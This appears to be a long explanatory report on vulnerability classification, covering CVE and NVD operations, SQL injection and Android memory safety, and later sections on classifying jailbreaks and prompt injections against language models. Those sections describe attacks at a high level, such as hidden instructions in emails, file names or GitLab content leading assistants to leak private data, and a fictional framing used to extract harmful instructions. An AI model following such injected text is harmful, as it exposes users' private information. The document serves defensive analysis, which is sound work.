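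CISA and the FBI blame developers' inattention for SQL injection, but they also point out that customers bear most of the cost. A page that pastes a user's text into a query works for ordinary surnames, so its developer may see no reason to change it. Programmers could use parameterised queries instead, but nothing forces them to unless their company's tools reject queries built by pasting in text.

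### Memory errors in Android

Memory-safety errors include reading or writing past the end of a buffer and using memory after releasing it. In C and C++, programmers mostly have to avoid these mistakes themselves. Rust gives them similar control over the machine but has protections built in. Its compiler normally rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, and checks while the program runs normally block reads and writes past the end of a buffer. Programmers can bypass some protections in blocks marked "unsafe", for instance to control hardware directly.

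Google concentrated on writing new code in Rust and left much of Android's old code in place. About 21 per cent of the new C, C++ and Rust code in Android 13 was in Rust, and nobody had yet found a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). Across all of Android, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The drop in the absolute number shows that the class shrank, whereas the share alone could have fallen because other flaws became more common.

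Vander Stoep also reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure rests on a single case, and attackers and researchers have had less time to examine the newer code. But even if they had missed 99 others, the rate would be 20 per million lines, still one-fiftieth of the C and C++ rate.

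The single case was CVE-2025-48530, a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust that Google fixed before release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, had put protected areas around the buffer, so any overflow would have crashed the program instead of corrupting other data. Android therefore has defences besides Rust, and Google's figures don't separate Rust's contribution to the decline from theirs.

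Rust also seems to have made development easier. Google's programmers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and code review took about 25 per cent less time. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, and many of the programmers worked in both languages, though Google did not assign the languages at random. Savings like these make it easier to persuade a company to adopt a safer language.

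Memory errors are not necessarily easier to eliminate than SQL injection. Google controls much of Android's code, while the SQL injection figures cover thousands of organisations. Memory errors remain a serious problem elsewhere. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025) ranks the weaknesses behind flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Use after free rose from ninth to second place, and writing outside a buffer came third.

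"Memory safety" is a useful class because it groups mistakes that share a fix. The NVD sometimes records a read past the end of a buffer as a write, or the reverse, but this doesn't affect a manager's choice of language, because Rust prevents both.

### Official campaigns against whole classes

CISA's Secure by Design programme tries to shift responsibility for security from customers to manufacturers. In the March 2024 alert on SQL injection, CISA and the FBI asked senior executives to have their companies' code reviewed for this class of flaw and to eliminate it from current and future products. The agencies encouraged customers to ask whether vendors had done such a review. They also recommended making parameterised queries the default and checking for them whenever a programmer proposes a change. According to IBM's *CISA and FBI release secure by design alert on cross-site scripting*,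 other alerts in the series cover cross-site scripting and directory traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder.

According to the alert, CISA and the FBI also want manufacturers to put an accurate CWE label on each CVE record, so that customers can see which kinds of mistake a company keeps making. This would pressure careless vendors, but it would also give them a reason to choose vague labels.

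In January 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, which judges whether a flaw is inexcusable by how easily the developer could have prevented it. The NCSC took the term "unforgivable" from *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities* (Christey, 2007), which applied it to flaws that even unskilled attackers can find within minutes by trying the most obvious attacks.

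The NCSC identified 11 mitigations for the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2023 list. It scored each from 1 to 3 on cost, on how widely developers know about it and on technical feasibility, with 1 the easiest. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. Four of the scores were:

| Mitigation | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Easy |
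| Output encoding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Easy |
| Libraries or frameworks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Medium |
| Choice of language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Hard |

An analyst judges a flaw by looking at what the developers changed to fix it. In the NCSC's example of an SQL injection flaw, the developers switched to a safer database library, removed a function and cleared some variables before use. The NCSC rated the first two changes as medium difficulty and the third as easy. The flaw was hard to find, but the NCSC still called it unforgivable because one of its root causes had an easy mitigation.

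The method makes developers look at causes, but its verdicts depend heavily on how the NCSC matches mitigations to weaknesses. The NCSC lists input validation for 14 of the 25 weaknesses, so more than half have at least one easy mitigation. For cross-site scripting, it lists only "libraries or frameworks", which it rates medium, and omits output encoding, even though its own example of output encoding is a web page. It lists the choice of language as a mitigation for reading or writing outside a buffer, but not for CWE-119, the broader class that contains both. An analyst who starts from the broader class could therefore miss this fix, which Google used.

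An easy fix for one flaw may do little to eliminate its class. CISA and the FBI warn against relying on input sanitization. Choosing another programming language, the mitigation the NCSC rates hardest, is central to Android's success in reducing memory-safety flaws. The NCSC's scores assume that a new product has the mitigation from the start, and it warns that adding one later costs much more. Google avoided much of that cost by using Rust for new code.

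The NCSC also wants to make the hard mitigations easier, for example by having operating systems offer only functions that programmers can't misuse in common ways. It cites a 41 per cent reduction in vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista after Microsoft banned strcpy, which copies text without checking whether it fits, and similar functions. Programmers could follow the ban without changing language.

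There is little evidence yet that the official campaigns themselves have reduced any class of flaw. The NCSC found that most of the 13 "unforgivable" flaws Christey listed in 2007 still existed in some form. It also supports a UK code of practice for software vendors, which the government planned to make voluntary at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Eradicate “Unforgivable” Vulnerabilities*.

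### Did the name or the fix come first?

CWE can't have produced parameterised queries, the main fix for SQL injection, because MySQL offered the underlying feature, prepared statements, two years before the first version of CWE. An informal name may have helped programmers before then. The official CWE number probably helped later, when CISA and the FBI needed to tell executives exactly which class to eliminate.

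Memory errors were named decades before Google began to eliminate them from Android. RISOS described missing checks on memory addresses in 1976, and Bishop noted that after the Internet worm, overflows like the one in fingerd kept turning up in web browsers and mail programs. To avoid these errors, programmers who wrote operating systems needed a safer language that still gave them control over the machine, which a taxonomy could not provide.

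Sometimes the fix or the tool determines the classes. IBM's scheme assigns each defect a type according to its fix, so no type can exist without a fix. Tsipenyuk and colleagues included only mistakes that a code scanner could detect. Treating the success of such tools as proof that the classes led to them would be circular. In Bishop's scheme, the classes can instead lead to fixes, because preventing the conditions behind known flaws should also block undiscovered ones. This is a good reason to classify flaws before a fix exists, but Protection Analysis shows that a usable tool can take a long time to arrive.

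A stronger test would compare similar companies with access to the same fix, only some of which classified their flaws. None of these cases includes that comparison. The evidence fits a more modest role for labels in helping people decide where to use a fix and check whether it worked. Vander Stoep justifies the attention to memory safety partly by how common these flaws used to be, which people can know only by counting them as a class. Without such a count, Google could still have adopted Rust, but it could not have shown that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android had fallen by more than three-quarters in five years.

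## What does it take to keep a shared vulnerability catalogue running?

A shared vulnerability catalogue needs reliable funding, rules for counting flaws and many people to check reports. CVE divides the work of naming flaws among more than 500 organisations, and it has kept publishing records even though the number of records doubled in 2026. A single agency analyses those records for the NVD, which has had a backlog since 2024 and now prioritises only some of them.

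### Ten names for one flaw

The flaw now called CVE-1999-0067 let outsiders run commands on a web server. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reports that the flaw had ten names and descriptions in different vendors' databases. Administrators who couldn't tell which flaw an alert referred to couldn't apply the right fix.

Mann and Christey proposed CVE as a "logical bridge" between such databases. In their example, entry 7002 in one company's scanner and entry 798 in another company's database both match the CVE entry for an NFS flaw, so they must match each other. Each company could keep its own definitions and descriptions of vulnerabilities. CVE needed no classes or rankings, which would only have caused more disputes. In a May 1999 exchange with Spafford, a participant wrote that "a taxonomy is more than we want to do", although the names still had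 to distinguish similar flaws.

Some vendors wanted CVE to do more. Aylward (1999), in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, quotes Ted Doty of the security company ISS, who said customers liked to sort flaws, for example to see the high-risk ones that might affect a particular operating system. CVE did not allow this. In the same discussion, Doty (1999) quotes Marcus Ranum, who found CVE "too basic" and expected vendors to wait and see.

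ISS's own database, X-Force, was among the most complete of the time, but Mann and Christey could not use it as the common list because ISS held the copyright and it could not be distributed freely. They observed that vulnerability information was often tied to commercial interests, and that many security organisations let only customers who had bought their tools see which flaws those tools covered. A competitor would also have been unwise to build its products around a list that ISS controlled. Mann and Christey therefore wanted CVE to be public and free to copy, and thought it might need a neutral authority to settle conflicts.

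### From report to record

Suppose the online shop's order page is part of a program that a small company sells to many shops, and a researcher finds the flaw in it. Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA whose scope best fits the product, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier.

If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a *Root*, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to get another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still secret, there is no such deadline, and the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure instead. This gives suppliers a good deal of influence over whether undisclosed flaws in their own products get identifiers.

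A CNA that assigns a number to a flaw must publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing the flaw. The record must name an affected product, state the type of flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source. This is more than the name and description that Mann and Christey had in mind. A CWE label is recommended but not required. NIST then adds the record to the NVD, where its analysts may "enrich" it with a weakness label, a severity score and a list of affected products.

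### One number or several?

CNAs count flaws mainly by asking whether developers could fix each one independently:

| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Developers can fix two flaws separately | Two |
| The CNA is unsure whether they can | One |
| Several products contain the same faulty code | One for all of them |
| Several products have the same flaw but do not share the code | One for each |
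| The CNA is unsure whether they share the code | One for each |
| Several products use a specification that has no secure option | One for all of them |
| Several products misuse a specification that has a secure option | One for each |

For example, the shop program might allow SQL injection on both its order page and its returns page. If each page builds its own database command, a programmer can fix either one alone, and the CNA should assign two numbers. If both pages call the same faulty routine, there is only one flaw to fix. An outsider who sees both pages misbehave in the same way can't tell which is the case. When there is doubt, the rules favour one number or several depending on the kind of uncertainty, so the yearly total of CVE records depends partly on these conventions.

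Duplicate records can arise when two researchers report the same flaw to different CNAs, or when several suppliers use the same faulty library and each assigns a number. CNAs are supposed to ask whether the researcher has already applied elsewhere, and to give the library's supplier the first chance to assign a number. If duplicates still occur, a CNA can merge them and reject the extra numbers, based partly on which number came first and which one people already use. It can also split one record into several.

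People also dispute whether something is a vulnerability. The record can then stay on the list with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. A CNA that cannot decide should assign a number anyway, so that people can identify and discuss the problem. That makes sense for a naming system, but it means a CVE number does not prove that a flaw is real, let alone serious.

### The NVD's backlog

NIST's *NVD News* (2024) documents a backlog that NIST could not clear as quickly as it expected. In February 2024, NIST warned of "temporary delays" in its analysis. In April it said the backlog was growing, partly because there was more software and partly because support from other agencies had changed. In May it hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year in September. In November it acknowledged that this estimate had been optimistic. It had a full team and was keeping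 up with new records, but its systems could not efficiently import the data that other organisations had prepared for the old ones.

New records then arrived faster than the team could process them. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. But CVE.ICU, a site that tracks the list, counted 48,150 new records that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The NVD therefore fell behind by roughly another 6,000 records in its most productive year.

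On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which it aims to enrich within one business day, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a presidential order defines as critical, according to IT Pro. All other new records get the lowest priority, though users can request enrichment by email. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the CNA has supplied one. It also moved the backlog from before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled". Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

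These priorities suit the US government better than some other users. A flaw in a program that only European hospitals use could wait indefinitely for analysis unless someone exploits it, and the hospitals would have to rely on whatever the CNA had supplied. But CNAs kept assigning numbers throughout the NVD's troubles because they didn't have to wait for NIST's analysis. This is good evidence for the decision to keep naming separate from classifying and ranking.

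### A single sponsor

CISA's contract with MITRE to run the CVE programme nearly expired in April 2025. Members of the CVE Board announced a new non-profit that could take over the list, and CISA agreed to continue the funding only at the last minute (Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025)). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports that the extension lasted 11 months.

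Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability response, said a year later that the programme's contracts and funding were secure and that "Funding has never been an issue" (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). The problem may have been the contract rather than a lack of money, but either can stop a catalogue. In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported a plan to put CISA's role into law (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026).

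The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* instead calls for an international catalogue. The US government has been CVE's only funder, and the institute wants other countries to share the costs and the governance. CISA argues that it should stay in charge because private owners would have conflicts of interest and might put shareholders before national security. The history of X-Force gives this argument some support, but the argument doesn't apply to a non-profit or a group of governments, which have no shareholders.

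The European Union has its own vulnerability database, but it is built around CVE identifiers. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), an official at the EU's cybersecurity agency told a conference in August 2026 that the agency did not see this as duplication. Sharing identifiers avoids a return to several names for each flaw, but the European database would need a new source of identifiers if CVE stopped issuing them.

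### More than 100,000 records in a year

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. Both figures are about twice the 2025 total, and about twice the 50,000 that an association of security response teams had forecast in February for all of 2026. Google's researchers found that monthly disclosures more than doubled during the year, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

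AI is the most plausible main cause of the jump. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told a reporter that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". The exact share is hard to check, because many researchers and companies use AI tools and no single one dominates. VulnCheck credits Anthropic, for instance, with only 442 of the year's records up to 9 November, or about 0.5 per cent. More CNAs also bring more flaws to light, but they can't explain much of the jump, since their number rose only from 502 at the end of March to just over 530 in August.

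The number of flaws that attackers exploit is growing too. VulnCheck finds that they remain about 1.4 per cent of the list, which implies that their number has roughly doubled along with it. Google's figures show slower growth, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The two organisations evidently count exploitation differently, because 1.4 per cent of 100,000 is 1,400, far more than Google counted. By either count, defenders seem to have more urgent flaws to deal with than before, but these are still a small part of the total.

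### AI companies as numbering authorities

The CVE Program has coped with growth mainly by authorising more CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). One of them, GitHub, published more than 7,000 identifiers between January and early August 2026. That summer, the programme also gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status so they could assign identifiers to the flaws their models find in certain software.

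The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for an initial six months, after which the programme will review the results. Participating AI companies must provide evidence that others can reproduce, have people validate the findings and propose a fix where feasible. If a product's supplier is a CNA, the AI company must let the supplier assign the CVE number. Otherwise, the company must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA. If no CNA has acted after 72 hours, the AI company can assign the number and publish the record.

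This 72-hour deadline prevents abandoned projects from holding up a record, but it gives little time to a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings, and it applies whether or not a fix is ready. However, the companies have a separate duty to notify suppliers before going public and to minimise the time in which attackers know about an unfixed flaw.

In the pilot, AI companies must also judge whether a flaw deserves a number. They should not number a flaw if attackers could reach it only in an installation that is unsupported or hardly matters for security in practice. This should keep some trivial flaws off the list, but it requires the companies to judge how other people use their software, which is harder than deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw.

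### "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled"

The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery on 30 July, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that a longer list is not a catastrophe, because CVE exists to solve a naming problem. Organisations are documenting flaws that might once have gone unrecorded, and only a small fraction need urgent action. Gamblin preferred to count the flaws that attackers exploit and the flaws that developers fix.

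Somebody has to check that a reported flaw is real, that it has no number yet and that the right CNA is handling it, although Gamblin is right that naming an existing flaw doesn't make anyone less safe. Some participants reported getting at least ten times as many reports as before. Many of these were duplicates or false alarms, and polished writing was no longer a sign of quality. Daniel Larson of CISA described flaws in abandoned projects for which no CNA was clearly responsible. Participants also said that AI helped them draft records and reproduce flaws, but for most teams this did not make up for the extra volume. The survey is weak evidence of how widespread these problems are, because the organisers treated it as a trial run and people with a heavy workload may have been more likely to attend.

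Leaders of the programme disagree about whether it can keep up. Cerkovnik said in August that CVE "will find a way to scale", but Katie Noble, a board member who works at Intel, said, "I don't think it is capable of keeping up at this point."

In September, CISA published a plan to improve CVE's governance, participation, data systems and records (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). Outside experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not deal with software identifiers, the standard names for products (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat had raised the same problem at the July forum. Companies still use inconsistent names for software components, so staff often have to work out by hand which products a flaw affects, even when it has a CVE number.

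## How should jailbreaks and prompt injections be classified?

A jailbreak or a prompt injection needs several labels, because developers can't tell from the attack's name which part of the system to repair. Most published schemes classify attacks or risks, while CWE classifies mistakes and works much better for the ordinary code around a model than for the model itself. Nobody knows how to build a useful model that never follows the wrong instruction, but developers can often limit the damage by restricting what the model can read and do.

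### Techniques and goals

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, divides attacks into *tactics* (the attacker's aims at each step) and *techniques* (ways of achieving those aims). Prompt injection and jailbreaking are both techniques. A company can use ATLAS to describe an incident from start to finish, but its single entry for jailbreaks covers many different tricks.

*Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, from the security company HiddenLayer, proposes a more detailed list of named techniques under the ATLAS entry for prompt injection. Examples include telling a model not to use the usual words of refusal and faking an earlier part of the conversation. A developer who knows which techniques work best against a model can adjust its filters or training to counter each technique instead of countering individual prompts. HiddenLayer accepts that its classes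 overlap and that one prompt may use several techniques.

It also keeps the attacker's objective separate from the techniques, because the writer's goal is rarely clear from the prompt. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) instead group 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques under 19 objectives, with direct prompt injection under "goal hijacking". They acknowledge that a technique often serves several objectives, which makes its place in the hierarchy partly arbitrary.

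HiddenLayer's arrangement is better for classifying real attacks because it follows Krsul's rule that people should classify by features they can observe. Cisco's arrangement may still suit people who plan tests, because they choose the objective themselves.

The 2025 edition of AI 100-2, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, treats the attacker's goal as one of several facets, along with the stage at which the attack happens and what the attacker knows and can do. For generative models, it lists four goals: making the system unavailable, corrupting what it does, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. The nerve-agent thriller enables misuse, while the email that gets an assistant to forward private messages compromises privacy.

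These two goals suggest a good reason to keep jailbreaks and prompt injections apart. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the developer has forbidden, whereas in the email case the user is the victim. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also distinguishes the two, but adds that jailbreaking can be a kind of prompt injection or the goal of one, so a single incident can be both.

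### Risks, layers and explanations

The best-known list comes from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks security risks. It released the third version of its top ten for language model applications on 4 August 2026, and practitioners again put prompt injection first despite fairly few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Sensitive information disclosure comes second and excessive agency (giving a model more power or independence than is safe) comes third, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*.

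The list mixes different kinds of things. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design mistake, disclosure of sensitive information is a consequence, and supply chain risks are a source of problems. The email case fits the first three of these at once. This overlap does little harm in a list meant to help developers set priorities, but it would make the list a poor basis for counting incidents. A separate top ten for AI agents, released in December 2025, adds to the overlap by highlighting agent behaviour hijacking, which prompt injection can cause, and identity and privilege abuse, which is close to excessive agency (OWASP, 2025).

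Surveys of research papers tend to sort vulnerabilities by part of the system. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agents and groups 13 types of vulnerability into four layers: perception, "brain", action and interaction. About 66 per cent of the papers dealt mainly with perception, where the survey puts both prompt injection and jailbreaking. Only 4.7 per cent dealt with action, which includes misuse of tools and escape from a restricted environment. These figures measure what researchers study, not how common each flaw is. The layers can also mislead developers, because an injection that enters through perception usually causes harm when the agent acts.

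Natanzi and Tang sort attacks into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and also record the attacker's capability, the method, the security objective at risk and the type of defence, so they don't have to choose one layer. They deliberately let attack names overlap. In their example, an attacker hides instructions in a document that an assistant later retrieves, and the assistant then leaks its own prompt and misuses a tool with too many privileges. Landwehr and colleagues took the same approach in 1994 but asked fewer questions.

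*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safeguards fail. One is *competing objectives*: developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. The other is *mismatched generalisation*: a model can understand some kinds of input, such as encoded text, that its safety training did not cover. These explanations come closest to root causes, and each suggests a different repair. Developers could change how training balances the two aims in the first case, and extend safety training to everything the model can read in the second. A single attack can exploit both failures, though. Wei and colleagues supported their account by designing attacks that worked on the models of 2023, which is weaker evidence than finding the cause inside a model.

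The table shows how five of these schemes would classify the thriller and the email:

| Scheme | What it sorts | Thriller jailbreak | Email injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Techniques | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Goals and stages | Enabling misuse, after deployment | Compromising privacy, after deployment |
| OWASP | Risks | Prompt injection | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency |
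| Natanzi and Tang | Stages, with other facets | Prompting | Retrieval and tool use |
| Wei and colleagues | Reasons for failure | Probably competing objectives | Outside its scope |

None of these labels is wrong, but only the last two rows and "excessive agency" tell a developer much about where to start work.

### CWE's AI entries

CWE is supposed to name the mistake itself. Version 4.20, which MITRE released on 30 April 2026, lists four weaknesses as specific to AI:

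| Entry | Level | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Class | A system that recognises images, sounds or other complex data does not cope with inputs altered to fool it |
| CWE-1426 | Base | A product does not properly check what a generative model produces |
| CWE-1427 | Base | A product puts outside text into a prompt in a way that leaves the model unable to tell it from the developer's instructions |
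| CWE-1434 | Base | A product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

The last three describe mistakes in how a product uses a model. None of the four covers a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent because its safety training was too narrow. An analyst could stretch CWE-1426 to cover the missing check on the chatbot's answer, but this would leave out the narrow safety training.

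The same release has a wider view for AI products, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, with 17 weaknesses. Thirteen are ordinary weaknesses, such as cross-site scripting and missing authorisation, and appear under a heading for general software weaknesses. Three of the four "AI-specific" entries also appear there, so the two headings overlap.

MITRE acknowledges in its notes that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses, and that most recent research has studied the attacks. Krsul and Bishop faced the same problem with ordinary software in the 1990s, but software analysts can compare faulty code with its repair. Someone who sees a model obey a hidden instruction may have only the instruction and the result.

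CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the entry for prompt injection (CWE-1427), reproduces MITRE's advice that another label might be needed for jailbreaking, or when a product builds prompts from third-party sources that it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The advice does not name that label. But the same entry warns that outside sources such as Wikipedia may contain malicious text, which makes the email case look like a standard example of CWE-1427. In November 2026, one organisation avoided the choice by giving a flaw in a program called DeepSeek-Reasonix both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

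CWE 5.0 followed on 28 October 2026. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes new fields for the stages of AI development, so an entry can now record that a mistake arises in training. CWE-1427 already uses these fields. It lists six places where the weakness can enter: design, programming, training, configuration, integration, and bundling the model with other software. The list is accurate, but a developer who sees only the label has to consider all six.

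Few people use the CWE-1427 label so far. CIRCL's database had 29 records under it in mid-November 2026, compared with more than 11,000 under CWE-125, which covers reading past a buffer. The records vary. In one, a user gets an assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a European vulnerability database, describes another, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file name and the programming tool Windsurf follows them. Salesforce labelled three of its own flaws CWE-1427, and its records for at least two of them list the resulting attack, such as manipulation of configuration files, in a separate field from the weakness.

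### Do flaws in AI software need new classes?

Several 2026 studies tested CWE on larger collections. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language models or related tools and found no new class of coding mistake. The most common CWE label was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each.

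The finding is useful, but the choice of data made it likely. Developers publish these advisories about code packages that they can fix and re-release. A chatbot's failure to refuse a request would rarely appear in one, whether or not it deserved its own class.

Shifat and colleagues then labelled 100 of the advisories with OWASP's 2025 risks. They marked 44 as supply chain risks, 20 as excessive agency and 18 as prompt injection, and 37 of the 100 got more than one label. They concluded that people need both schemes, because CWE describes how the code fails and OWASP describes how the use of a model exposes it.

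In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether the attack needs the model at all. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers traced each attack from the attacker's input to the operation that did the damage. Only 41 attacks depended on something the model did. The true number may be higher because they left out cases with too little evidence, but most of the flaws were clearly ordinary software flaws in AI components.

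One of the 41 was in Langroid, a toolkit for building agents. An attacker could get the agent to write a malicious expression in a field meant for a calculation. The program then evaluated the expression, which could let the attacker run commands. "Code injection" is a correct label for this flaw, as it would be if a person had typed the expression into a web form. In both cases, the programmer could fix the flaw by evaluating only harmless calculations.

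Ma and colleagues object that the label leaves out how the model took part. A tester who tried malicious expressions only in the program's ordinary inputs would miss this flaw. They therefore sorted the 41 cases by what happened to the model's output:

| What the application did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran code or an expression that the model had written | 20 |
| Ran a database query that the model had written | 7 |
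| Let the model choose or direct a privileged action | 7 |
| Displayed the model's output unsafely | 4 |
| Parsed the output unsafely or passed it to the wrong routine | 3 |

In 34 of the 41 cases (every row except the third), the application used the model's output without enough care. OWASP calls this improper output handling, and ReversingLabs notes that it fell from fifth place in OWASP's 2025 ranking to last in 2026. The two results need not conflict, since 41 cases is a small sample and OWASP ranks what practitioners worry about. But the ranking puts an attack first and one of the main mistakes that let it do damage last, so a developer who followed its order might start by fixing the wrong thing.

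*Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) finds CWE too coarse in some places and too fine in others. It covers applications that use "System One" models, which return a structured decision and a probability for a program to act on. These models first appeared in September 2026, and by late November Li and colleagues had found 1,359 vulnerabilities in 523 applications and matched them to 135 CWE entries.

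The CWE entry "incorrect authorisation" covered both an overly generous list of permitted actions that skipped the model's check and a program that let the model give an approval reserved for a human, which need different repairs. CWE also had separate entries for failing to check that a model's answer was of the right type and failing to check that its probabilities added up to one, although a developer would probably fix both in the same routine. Li and colleagues built 17 types of their own. The type for prompts and evidence from untrusted sources contained only 35 of the vulnerabilities, or 2.6 per cent. The largest type, sending sensitive data where it should not go, contained 202.

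Li and colleagues also complained that some CWE entries overlap because one is a special case of the other. This objection is weaker because Heartbleed's labels were nested in the same way and were still compatible.

Together, the studies support classifying flaws in the code with CWE and recording the model's role in a separate field. A new top-level class for "AI vulnerabilities" would mostly contain path errors, missing permission checks and other mistakes that programmers already know how to fix.

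### One GitLab flaw from four viewpoints

Programming teams use GitLab to store code and discuss tasks on pages called issues, some of which are private. The vulnerability CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GitLab reserved the CVE number in April 2024 and published the record, labelled CWE-1427, in February 2025. In the record, GitLab tells customers to upgrade and links to two reports that only authorised people can open.

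The record's severity fields show that the attacker needed an ordinary account and that another user had to do something. A plausible sequence is that the attacker left text where GitLab's AI features would read it, and someone with access to the private issue then used one of those features. The model followed the attacker's text and put the private contents somewhere the attacker could see them. Bishop and Bailey's method of changing the viewpoint gives this flaw at least four labels:

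| Viewpoint | What went wrong | Label | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | GitLab put an outsider's text into a prompt without keeping it apart from instructions | CWE-1427 | Mark outside text clearly or leave it out |
| Model | The model obeyed text that it should only have read | No separate CWE entry | Train the model to rank instructions by source |
| Access controls | The assistant could read private material while handling an outsider's text | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges | Remove that access for the task |
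| Consequence | Private contents reached an outsider | CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information | Block the route out, for example by removing links to outside sites from answers |

The report would go to different teams depending on its label. Whoever writes the prompts would make the first repair, while another company may have to make the second if GitLab buys the model. The third and fourth need no changes to the model.

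Even the access label is debatable. An outsider obtained a private document, which suggests "missing authorisation", but "unnecessary privileges" fits better. If the assistant was working for someone who was allowed to read the issue, an authorisation check would have passed. The assistant had valid permission and used it for the wrong person, which security researchers call a *confused deputy* problem. MITRE lists "excessive agency" as another name for unnecessary privileges.

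By MITRE's rules, CWE-200 is the least useful label because it names the consequence, which was the most common error Nong and colleagues found in their audit. But here, addressing the consequence may be a more reliable repair than fixing the supposed root cause. GitLab can test whether answers still contain links to outside sites, but it has no comparable test to prove that a model will ignore every hidden instruction.

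### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In both, a program joins its own instructions to untrusted text, which then takes control. CWE still classifies the two as related and lists prompt injection under command injection.

The UK's NCSC rejected the comparison with SQL injection in a December 2025 post titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A parameterised query keeps the SQL command separate from user input. A language model instead receives a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark the boundary and train the model to treat the two differently, but this only makes mistakes less likely. The NCSC therefore thinks it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection as fully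 as SQL injection. It prefers to think of a model as a deputy that will always be confusable, and it worries that people who trust the analogy will wait for a fix like parameterised queries.

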